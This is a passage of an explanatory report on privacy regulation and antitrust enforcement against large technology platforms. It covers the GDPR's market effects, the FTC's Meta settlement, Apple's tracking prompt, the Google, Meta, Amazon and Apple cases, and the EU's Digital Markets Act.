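The GDPR took effect across the EU on one day, which helps researchers separate its effects from those of other changes. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) covers more than 27,000 of the world's top websites and the outside technology companies, or vendors, that each used. Vendors place advertisements, count visitors and load videos, and many collect personal data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%.

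But websites mostly kept the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's market share. If four vendors each have a quarter of a market, and one then grows to 43% while the others shrink to 19% each, concentration rises by about 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, particularly from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. *European privacy law and global markets for data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and similarly found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained a significant amount.

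A rule that limits the use of data can strengthen the companies that have the most data. If a recipe website has to check that each of its ten vendors follows the GDPR, its owner will probably drop an obscure advertising company before dropping Google, which has better products and can afford more lawyers. Johnson and colleagues also point to these two advantages. Google and Facebook deal directly with billions of people and can ask them for consent, whereas few people have heard of the small companies that track them through other websites. A large platform can also combine data from its own services, while smaller companies have to get it from one another.

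Supporters of the GDPR blame weak enforcement. They argue that small websites obeyed because they could not afford a fine, while Google and Facebook kept collecting data and fought the regulators in court. The timing of the effects partly supports this. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, perhaps because websites had expected a crackdown that did not come. But the effects lasted among advertising vendors, whom regulators examined most closely. This suggests that enforcement changes behaviour, but not that more of it would help small competitors. To help them, regulators would probably have to restrict how the largest companies use data within their own services, which nobody has properly tested because Meta's advertising case has moved slowly.

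Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied tracking directly, using data from a company that worked for many online travel sites. They compared visitors from countries inside and outside the EU. The company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers because people could now refuse tracking, but it could follow the rest for longer, and each was worth more to advertisers. The researchers suggest this is because many of those who refused had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies. Someone who deletes cookies every week looks like a new customer each time, so losing these people made the data cleaner. The EU rule gave people a better way to refuse tracking, and advertisers lost less than the 12.5% figure implies.

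The largest estimate of harm from the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Their economic model implies that consumers eventually lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The counts are more reliable than the model. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and because the app store is worldwide, there was no unaffected group of apps to compare them with. The estimate also leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. Still, the loss would be hard to make up if one of the missing apps would have become as successful as Instagram.

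Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud computing provider and found in 2024 that European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones two years after the GDPR took effect. The study covers companies that rent computing power. Platforms such as Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the finding may not apply to them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

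### California's privacy act and its imitators

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, and Congress has not passed any general privacy bill. The most important American privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. He spent about $3 million of his own money on a ballot initiative, which lets Californians vote directly on a proposed law if enough of them sign a petition. More than 600,000 people signed. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to a campaign against the initiative, though Facebook stopped supporting the campaign after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

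Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June 2018, the last day he could do so. A law that voters approve is much harder for legislators to amend, so even the companies preferred a bill. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on the day of the deadline with no votes against, about a week after its sponsors introduced the final version. The backlash clearly contributed in this case, but its effect depended on a procedure that let one wealthy citizen set a deadline.

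The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020. It lets Californians find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. Unlike the GDPR, which requires a company to have a legal basis before it uses any data, the act generally lets companies collect data until somebody objects. Companies argued that they were not "selling" data when they passed it to advertising partners without being paid in cash. In November 2020 Californians approved a second initiative from Mactaggart, which gave them the right to refuse this kind of sharing as well and created a specialist privacy regulator.

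By the end of 2024, 19 states had passed general privacy laws. Most followed a milder model Virginia adopted in 2021, under which only the state attorney general can sue. Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had given the Virginia bill's sponsor an early draft. Companies have to comply with these laws, but they can also cite the weaker ones to argue against stricter rules.

### The $5 billion Facebook settlement

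Because the United States had no general privacy law, the FTC had to accuse Facebook of deceiving its users. Facebook had settled an earlier case in 2012 by agreeing to an order that forbade it to mislead users about privacy. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by sharing the data of users' friends with apps, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about one month of its revenue. The FTC (2019) described the penalty as almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere.

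The settlement also changed how Facebook must make decisions for the next 20 years. An independent committee of its board oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss its members on his own. He must certify every three months that the company is following its privacy programme, and he can face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. An outside assessor tests the programme. Facebook must review every new product for privacy risks before releasing it, and it may not use phone numbers that people provide for security to target advertisements.

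NDTV pointed out at the time that the FTC's settlement with Facebook let the company keep collecting the same data about its users and, for the most part, targeting advertisements in the same way. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, argued that it did not change the business model that had caused the violations.

In May 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the terms of its settlement with Meta, which a federal judge, Timothy Kelly, had approved in April 2020. It said that the assessor had found gaps in Meta's privacy programme. It proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of anyone under 18, and from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed that Meta had closed the gaps. Meta went to court, arguing that only Kelly's court could change the settlement. Kelly ruled that he had no authority over the matter, but an appeals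 court overruled him in May 2025 and sent the case back, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports.

The government replied in April 2026 that when Meta signed the settlement, the law already let the FTC modify its own orders, and that Meta could appeal afterwards, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Meta's lawyers were still arguing the opposite before a judge in November 2026. The answer matters for any settlement meant to last 20 years. If the FTC is right, it can update the terms as products change, whereas Meta's position would require it to persuade a court each time. Hardly anyone in 2019 would have thought to ask for a ban on using minors' data to train AI, but by 2026 a possible ban was among the restrictions at stake, according to Yuan and Swift's *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop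 reopening* (2026).

More than eight years after the scandal, a state court ordered a much larger penalty over it. New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 under its ordinary consumer protection law, and in September 2026 a jury found that the company had misled people about privacy and about how it handled harmful posts. The jurors counted more than 43 million violations, based on how many people each misleading statement had reached. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The judge calculated that this justified more than $219 billion, but reduced the penalty to $25 billion. Meta is appealing, and argued in court filings that the state had not proved that any consumer was actually misled. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the ruling was unlikely to affect the value of the company, which is worth nearly $2 trillion.

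### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple did more immediate damage to Meta's advertising business than any privacy regulator had. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps could once read freely. If someone saw an advertisement for shoes on Facebook and later bought them in the shop's app, Facebook could use the code to connect the two. It could then tell the shop that the advertisement had worked and look for similar customers. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people this way, and most people refused.

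In February 2022 Meta estimated that Apple's limits on tracking across apps would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Its share price fell by 26% the next day. Its annual revenue fell for the first time, from $118 billion in 2021 to $117 billion in 2022. Competition from TikTok and a weakening economy also contributed. Meta recovered by using AI to predict which advertisements would work with less information from other apps, and its revenue reached $165 billion in 2024. Many small online shops could not do the same. A study by Guy Aridor and colleagues found that the retailers most dependent on Meta's advertising lost revenue relative to others, and that small ones suffered most.

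Apple also had a commercial interest in the rule. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2021 that Apple's own advertisements accounted for 58% of iPhone app downloads that came from clicking an advertisement, up from 17% a year earlier. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had introduced the prompt. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but objected that other companies had to ask users for permission twice while Apple's own apps did not. Apple's rule reduced Meta's power over users' data partly because Apple could impose terms on app developers.

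The prompt worked quickly because Apple controlled the phone and made refusing as easy as accepting. Consent banners rarely make refusing that easy, since each website designs its own and has a reason to make it tedious. Legislators can require a similarly easy choice without relying on Apple. A law that California passed in October 2025 requires web browsers to offer, from January 2027, a single setting that signals to every website not to sell or share the user's data.

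## American antitrust cases, 2019 to 2026

The GDPR restricted what platforms could do with data, but it left their market power in place and may even have helped Google. Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, addresses that power directly. It lets a judge cancel a company's contracts, make it share technology with competitors or order it to sell part of its business. Between 2020 and 2024, federal agencies and groups of states filed five major antitrust suits against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple.

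### What the government has to prove

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors instead of by offering something better. The government therefore has to define a market and show that the company has monopoly power in it and used exclusionary conduct to get or keep that power.

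The outcome of a case often depends on how the court defines the market. Suppose one company sells 90% of the bicycles in a city. If all bicycle prices rose by 5% and nearly everyone still bought bicycles, bicycles would be a market and the company would probably have a monopoly. But if so many people bought electric scooters instead that the price rise was unprofitable, the market would include scooters, and the same company might have only 40% of it. Judges usually look for a lasting share of about two-thirds or more, along with barriers that keep new competitors out.

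Exclusionary conduct is also hard to identify, because a low price or a better product hurts competitors too. From the late 1970s, judges increasingly dealt with this problem by asking whether a company's conduct harmed consumers, above all by raising prices. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued for this approach in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), partly because courts had sometimes protected small companies from more efficient ones at consumers' expense.

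The approach discouraged cases against platforms. Google's search engine and Facebook were free to use, and Amazon was famous for low prices. Courts could in principle consider worse quality or slower innovation, but these are much harder to measure than price. The Supreme Court added further obstacles. In 1993 it ruled that pricing below cost breaks the law only if the company is likely to recover its losses later. In 2018 it ruled that anyone suing a credit card network must show harm to shoppers and merchants taken together. Platforms could try to use the same argument about their own two groups of customers.

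The last comparable government case, against Microsoft, began in 1998. In 2000 the trial judge ordered the company split in two. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but overturned the breakup, for reasons that later mattered a great deal to Google.

### The critics and the House inquiry

In January 2017 Lina Khan, then a Yale law student, published *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. Courts assumed that a company would not sell at a loss for years, but she argued that Amazon could because its investors rewarded growth over profit. She also argued that low prices today reveal little about a company that competes with the merchants who depend on it. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, made a broader case against concentrated private power in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Opponents called the movement "hipster antitrust" and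 replied that, without the consumer test, judges would have no reliable way to tell harmful conduct from tough competition.

Khan then joined the staff of a House of Representatives inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, which ran from June 2019 to October 2020 under the Democrat David Cicilline. It collected about 1.3 million documents and questioned the four chief executives together. In one 2012 email exchange, Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the aim of buying companies like Instagram was to neutralise a competitor, hire talent or improve Facebook's service. Zuckerberg replied that it was a combination of neutralising a competitor and improving the service.

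The inquiry also found that Google had made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020 (Vaheesan 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). The Democratic majority's report recommended separating platforms from businesses that compete on them. Some Republicans agreed with much of its analysis but opposed breakups, and Congress did not pass the main bills that followed.

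The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report appeared, but the department had been investigating the company since 2019, so the House inquiry probably did more to build support for the case than to start it. Khan became chair of the FTC in 2021. The first two suits were filed in Donald Trump's first term and the other three in Joe Biden's, and officials in Trump's second term continued all five.

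| Company and subject | Who sued, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Justice Department and states, October 2020 | Google lost, and both sides have appealed |
| Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | FTC, December 2020 | Meta won, and the FTC has appealed |
| Google, advertising technology | Justice Department and states, January 2023 | Google lost but avoided a breakup, and has appealed |
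| Amazon, online marketplace | FTC and states, September 2023 | Awaiting trial |
| Apple, iPhone | Justice Department and states, March 2024 | Awaiting trial |

### Google's payments for default search

Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. Google's payments to all its partners, including Samsung, mobile networks and the maker of Firefox, exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Apple received 36% of what Google earned from searches in Safari. The contracts generally made Google the only default, and some contracts for Android phones also barred partners from installing a rival search engine.

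Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these contracts were illegal. He accepted that Google had the best search engine, but the contracts denied rivals most of the search and click data they needed to improve. The lack of data hurts rivals most on rare searches, because Google receives far more of them than Microsoft's Bing does. On mobile phones, Google handled 94.9% of searches and Bing 1.3%. Google argued that people could switch in a few taps and that its partners chose it for its quality. Mehta found that most people keep the default, and that Google had been able to raise the price of search advertisements without worrying about competitors. The case could therefore be decided under the consumer-price approach, with advertisers as the customers who paid more.

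Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). For six years Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser, its Assistant or its Gemini AI app. It may not make installing any of them a condition of access to its app store, or pay for a default that lasts longer than a year. It must give qualified competitors part of its web index and some data about how people use its search engine, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own technology. A technical committee helps enforce the order.

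Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement, which would have been the most disruptive remedy short of a breakup. Apple and the others would probably have kept Google as the default at first because their customers preferred it, and Google would have saved tens of billions of dollars. If they had chosen another search engine, they would have earned less, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it might go out of business. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, predicted that a ban could move 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found her estimate too speculative.

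### Why a rival cannot outbid Google

In a hypothetical example, a phone maker is selling the default search position on its phones, and its customers make 1 billion searches a year. Google earns 5 cents from each search, while a rival with fewer advertisers earns 3 cents. If the rival becomes the default, some people switch back to Google, which still receives 400 million searches.

The two companies are therefore bidding for the other 600 million searches, which are worth $30 million to Google and $18 million to the rival. Even if the rival offered all $18 million, Google could win by offering $19 million. Banning exclusive contracts does not change this. The phone maker may now install the rival's app as well, but it can still sell the default to only one company, and Google still makes the highest offer.

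Now suppose access to Google's data raises the rival's earnings to 4 cents a search. The position is then worth $24 million to the rival, so Google has to pay the phone maker more, but Google still wins. The rival wins only if it earns more per search than Google does, or if the phone maker thinks the rival's product is so much better that it will accept less money. If a court barred Google from bidding, the rival might win the position for a few million dollars. Searches would move to the rival, but the phone maker would lose most of its income from the position, which was the harm Mehta wanted to avoid.

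Mehta acknowledged in his opinion that Google "can pay more" and that continued payments could weaken his other remedies. He thought this risk had become easier to accept because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might replace ordinary search. Companies such as OpenAI, unlike small search engines, could afford to bid against Google. He said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not return.

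Evidence on the data-sharing remedy is discouraging. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with people who used Google on desktop computers, and Mehta cited their results. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, but would move only about 1% of the market to Bing. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by just 1.1 percentage points. Of the people who accepted money to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. This suggests that people need to spend time with a competitor before they will leave Google, and a default is more likely than a menu to get them to do that. Data sharing may have a larger effect on phones, where Bing has far less data of its own, or for companies smaller than Microsoft.

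Both sides appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*), while the government argues that the remedies are too weak (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision is unlikely before 2027. Meanwhile, the two sides are still arguing in Mehta's court about what his order requires. In October 2026 Google accused the government of demanding measures that he had never intended (Law360, *Google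 Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### Google's advertising technology

The second Google case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, a program called a publisher ad server decides which advertisement will fill each empty space. It can offer the space to an ad exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers while the page loads. Google owned the leading product at each step, so it acted for both the sellers and the buyers of ad space and also ran the auction between them. Its ad server, DFP, came from DoubleClick, whose purchase the FTC had cleared in 2007. Its exchange, AdX, was the largest, and huge numbers of small advertisers placed bids through its AdWords tool.

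Newspapers depended on bids from AdX, Google's ad exchange. Google let them receive these bids in real time only if they also used its ad server, DFP, so a newspaper that used another company's ad server would lose a large part of its income. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that this was illegal tying and that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She rejected the government's claim about tools for advertisers.

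Owning both products also let Google favor its own exchange, AdX, in the auctions. Under its "Last Look" policy, AdX could see the best competing bid before making its own. If another exchange offered a newspaper $2 for a thousand views, AdX could win with $2.01, even if its advertiser would have paid $3. Newspapers responded by setting higher minimum prices for AdX than for other exchanges, but Google banned this. AdX kept about 20% of what advertisers paid, and competition did not push that fee down.

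The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and to publish the code that picks the winning advertisement in DFP. It also wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema rejected all three demands and imposed rules on Google's conduct instead.

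Newspapers will be able to use either DFP or AdX without the other. DFP must work as well with other exchanges as with AdX, and give them the same information during an auction. AdWords may not favor Google's own products when sending bids unless that serves the advertiser's goals. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, reports that a monitor and a technical committee will check compliance and that the rules last six years. The government had sought at least ten. Brinkema also left out DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, and nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation.

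The Justice Department called the changes substantial but left open the possibility of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has appealed. It also faces publishers' claims for damages, which American antitrust law triples. Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a large group of website publishers are opposing Google's attempt to postpone a trial in New York, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The government's case included no payment to the publishers for past losses, so these private suits are their main chance of recovering money.

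### Why the judges refused to break up Google

A court order to sell Chrome or AdX would have been a structural remedy, which changes what a company owns. Mehta and Brinkema both preferred behavioural remedies, which change only how a company acts.

Mehta relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's 2001 Microsoft ruling, which held that a court needs clearer evidence that illegal conduct caused a monopoly to order a breakup than to order other remedies. Google's contracts had helped preserve its dominance, but so had good engineering and years of investment, and Mehta could not find that the contracts mattered enough to justify a forced sale of Chrome. He also pointed out that Google had broken the law through its contracts, not by owning Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser depends on Google's systems for security and updates. Even Chipty expected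 a sale to move only 7% of searches to competitors.

The test for causation favours companies that have broken the law for a long time. A search engine that receives most of a country's searches for a decade will improve because of them, and no one can then say how good it would have been without the contracts that made it the default. Mehta acknowledged that Google's quality owed something to its defaults. But the government had to separate the effects of quality and defaults, and the evidence for doing so would have come from a competitive market that never existed.

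Brinkema thought a sale would be complicated and that rules requiring Google to treat other exchanges equally could achieve the same result. Montoya reports that Brinkema also thought AI might threaten ordinary web advertising, and agreed with Google that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She criticised the government for not having found a buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. The Justice Department had conceded the point in court, according to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*. During closing arguments, Brinkema had also worried that Google would appeal against a breakup and might keep everything for years during the appeal.

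Opponents of both decisions reply that a company with an incentive to cheat will find ways around any rule. In its filings the Justice Department warned of "competition-by-decree", in which judges and officials supervise a technology that its owner understands much better than they do. Montoya cites evidence that Google replaced each unpopular tactic it dropped with a new one and violated orders from competition authorities abroad. Vaheesan, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, points out that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy and does not accept hardship to the offender as a reason to withhold it. He also doubts that companies as rich as Apple and Samsung needed Mehta's protection.

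These objections are much stronger in the advertising case. Google will favour AdX whenever it can because it owns both AdX and the server that sends it business, and a sale would have removed that motive. The monitor now has to detect favouritism in a system that handles 55 million requests a second, by Google's own estimate in ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Digiday responds to the judges' caution by arguing that a market that changes too quickly for anyone to plan a breakup probably also changes too quickly for a monitor. In the search case, by contrast, a sale of Chrome would have left Google free to keep paying Apple. The government lost more in that case when Mehta allowed those payments than when he let Google keep its browser.

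Investors did not see the search remedies as a serious threat. ABC News reported that Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after Mehta's decision, adding $1.3 trillion to its value, though enthusiasm for its AI products explains much of that. By September 2026 the two federal agencies had failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, two against Google and one against Meta, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

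### Meta and the arrival of TikTok

The FTC accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp before they could threaten Facebook, and wanted it to sell both. It defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It said Facebook and Instagram competed there only with Snapchat and a very small service called MeWe, and that TikTok and YouTube belonged to a different market because people used them for entertainment.

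Judge James Boasberg rejected this definition on 18 November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Meta reports that Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos, many of which an algorithm had selected from strangers' accounts, as on TikTok. People still shared things with friends, but increasingly by private message.

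Boasberg also examined what people did when they could not use one of the apps. India banned TikTok in 2020, the app briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, and Facebook and YouTube had outages. He also considered an experiment in which researchers paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less. This evidence convinced him that users treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Meta's apps. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes his finding that the four apps had "nearly identical" features. Once he added TikTok and YouTube to the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

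The FTC objected that this kind of switching can be misleading. When a monopolist has raised its price as far as it can, some customers will be close to leaving for a poor substitute. The substitute then looks like real competition, although customers would ignore it if the monopolist charged a fair price. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials. Facebook is free, so the argument would have to be that Meta had let its apps get worse, for example by showing too many advertisements, and Boasberg was not persuaded.

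The FTC probably lost because the case came to trial too late. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains, the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of its power when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, two years before the FTC sued, and had more than 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025. In 2021 Boasberg dismissed the first version of the complaint for lack of evidence about Meta's market share, and dismissed a parallel suit by 46 states because they had waited too long. The second version of the FTC's complaint survived, but the trial did not begin until April 2025. The FTC would have had a better chance at an earlier trial, because in 2018 Facebook and Instagram still fit its description of them much more closely.

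TikTok's success can also support Meta's argument. If a new app could attract more than half of Americans within seven years, Meta's network effects were weaker than its critics believed. But TikTok belonged to ByteDance, which was already huge in China and could spend heavily on attracting users. Its success is poor evidence that a company as small as Instagram could have done the same alone. Boasberg never decided whether the purchases had harmed competition, because his definition of the market decided the case.

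Tech Policy Press' *Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* called the ruling arguably the antitrust movement's most significant setback so far. The FTC appealed in January 2026. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged the D.C. Circuit not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

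### Amazon and Apple

The FTC and 17 states accused Amazon in 2023 of keeping prices high across the internet. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a kettle on Amazon and $95 on its own website, where it pays lower fees. The FTC says that Amazon looks for such discounts and punishes the seller by making the kettle harder to find or buy on Amazon, so the seller raises the price on its own website to $100. Other marketplaces then cannot attract shoppers by charging sellers lower fees. The FTC also says that Amazon in effect makes sellers use its warehouses to qualify for Prime delivery. Amazon replies that it is refusing to promote bad deals, and that its delivery service is popular because it works well.

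Khan led the FTC when it sued Amazon, but the complaint is more conventional than her 2017 article. The agency mainly accuses Amazon of making things more expensive, a kind of harm that Bork's followers recognise. Judge John Chun set the trial for February 2027.

In its case against Apple, the Justice Department alleges that the company makes it harder to leave the iPhone by holding back messaging with Android phones, smartwatches from other companies, digital wallets, and apps that stream games or combine many services. Someone whose watch works properly only with an iPhone will hesitate to buy a different phone. Apple says that these limits protect privacy and security, and that judges should not design its products. A judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. As in the Meta case, the outcome may depend heavily on how the market is defined, because Apple's share is larger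 if the market includes only expensive smartphones in the United States.

### Epic's cases against the app stores

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, achieved more against Apple's app store than any government agency in the United States. Apple and Google took up to 30% of what people spent inside apps. In August 2020 Epic deliberately broke their rules by letting players pay it directly at a lower price. Both companies removed *Fortnite* within hours, and Epic sued them the same day.

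Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved that Apple was a monopolist. She defined the market as mobile game transactions, of which Apple had a little over half. But she found that Apple's anti-steering rule, which banned developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere, broke a California law on unfair competition. She ordered Apple to drop the rule.

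The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then let developers link to their own websites but charged them up to 27% of what people spent there. A developer that also had to pay a bank or card company to process the payment saved almost nothing. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court, referred the matter to federal prosecutors and banned any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said Apple might be entitled to charge something. Mehta and Brinkema chose the same kind of remedy for Google, so Google may also be able to use the details of its orders to recover much of what it would otherwise lose.

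Epic won more completely against Google than against Apple, even though Google lets people install apps from outside its store and Apple generally did not. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps and payments within them. The jury accepted a market that covered only Android. Google had also paid developers and phone makers to discourage rival stores, which Apple had no need to do. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to allow rival stores inside its own and share its catalogue of apps with them, and an appeals court upheld the order in July 2025.

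In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement to replace much of Donato's order. Google would reduce its commission to between 9% and 20% on many purchases and make other app stores easier to install until 2032. Donato questioned whether two companies should be able to negotiate away an order that protected every other developer. The settlement reportedly collapsed in September 2026. Without it, Google must follow Donato's original order, which helps rival stores more than the settlement would have but does not cap Google's commission.

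## Europe's rules for gatekeepers, 2010 to 2026

When the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, the European Commission had been investigating the company for almost ten years. The Commission, the EU's executive body, also enforces EU competition law. It can find that a company has broken the law and fine it without going to court first. The company can then appeal to the EU's General Court and finally to the Court of Justice.

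### The Google Shopping case

Foundem, a price comparison website run by a British married couple, almost vanished from Google's search results soon after its launch in 2006. Google used filters that pushed down websites with little content of their own, and comparison sites mostly list other shops' products. Google did not apply these filters to its own comparison service, which it later showed in a box with pictures at the top of the page. Foundem complained to the European Commission in November 2009, and the Commission opened a formal investigation a year later.

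The Commission first tried to settle, negotiating three versions of a deal under which Google would have displayed rivals' links near its own. The complainants objected, and the last version collapsed in 2014. A new competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, brought formal charges in 2015, and in June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. Much of its evidence was about clicks. The first result on Google's second page got about 1% of them, and even the best-placed rival comparison site appeared on average on the fourth page. After Google demoted them, some rivals lost 85% of their traffic in Britain and up to 92% in Germany.

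The Court of Justice confirmed the decision in September 2024, almost 15 years after Foundem's complaint. Foundem had closed in 2016.

The Commission's order also achieved less than rivals had hoped. It required Google to treat other comparison sites like its own, but let Google decide how. Google made its shopping service bid against the others for places in the box. A comparison site that earned 50 cents from each visitor might have to bid 45 cents to attract one. Google's shopping service faced the same prices and had to cover its own costs, but its payments went to its parent company.

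### The Android and advertising cases

The Commission also fined Google in three other competition cases.

| Subject | Investigation opened | Decision and fine | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones | April 2015 | July 2018, €4.34 billion | The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google appealed again |
| Search advertisements on other websites | July 2016 | March 2019, €1.49 billion | The General Court annulled the fine in September 2024 |
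| Advertising technology | June 2021 | September 2025, €2.95 billion | Google announced an appeal |

In the Android case, the Commission found that Google had required phone makers to install its search engine and Chrome if they wanted its app store, and had paid some of them to install no other search engine. Judge Mehta ruled against similar payments in the United States six years later. To comply with the Commission's decision, Google offered new Android users in Europe a list of search engines, but at first it auctioned the places on the list. Small search engines such as DuckDuckGo complained that they could not afford to bid, and Google stopped charging for places in 2021.

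The advertising technology case against Google covered much the same conduct as the American one. In 2023 the Commission suggested that only a sale of part of the business would end Google's conflict of interest. When it fined Google in 2025, it let the company propose a solution first, and Google offered changes that did not include a sale.

### Why the Commission wanted rules in advance

As in an American antitrust case, the Commission has to prove that a company dominates a market and that a particular practice harms competition. The final order covers only that practice. By the time the appeals end, the company may have replaced the practice with another, and the rivals that complained may have gone out of business.

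An ex ante rule binds a company in advance, without regulators having to prove in each case that it has harmed competition. Similarly, to enforce a speed limit, the police only have to measure a car's speed, whereas a charge of dangerous driving requires evidence about the road, the traffic and the driver.

The European Parliament and national governments encouraged the European Commission in 2020 to explore rules for platforms, and an expert group supported the idea, according to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act that December. It became law in 2022, and the first companies had to comply from 7 March 2024.

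Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, note that most of the Act's duties trace back to earlier EU competition cases. The ban on self-preferencing, for example, resembles the Shopping decision. The duties therefore rest on evidence of real conduct, but they fit the search engines and app stores of the 2010s better than newer products such as AI assistants.

### Who counts as a gatekeeper

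The Act applies to gatekeepers, companies that the Commission designates because businesses must pass through their services to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough, operates widely enough and has enough users:

- Its annual turnover in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) has been at least €7.5 billion for three years, or its average market value in the last year was at least €75 billion.
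- It provides the same service, such as a search engine or a social network, in at least three EU countries.
- The service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

A company can argue that it meets these thresholds without being an important gateway. Apple successfully argued this for iMessage, and Microsoft for Bing. The Commission can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system.

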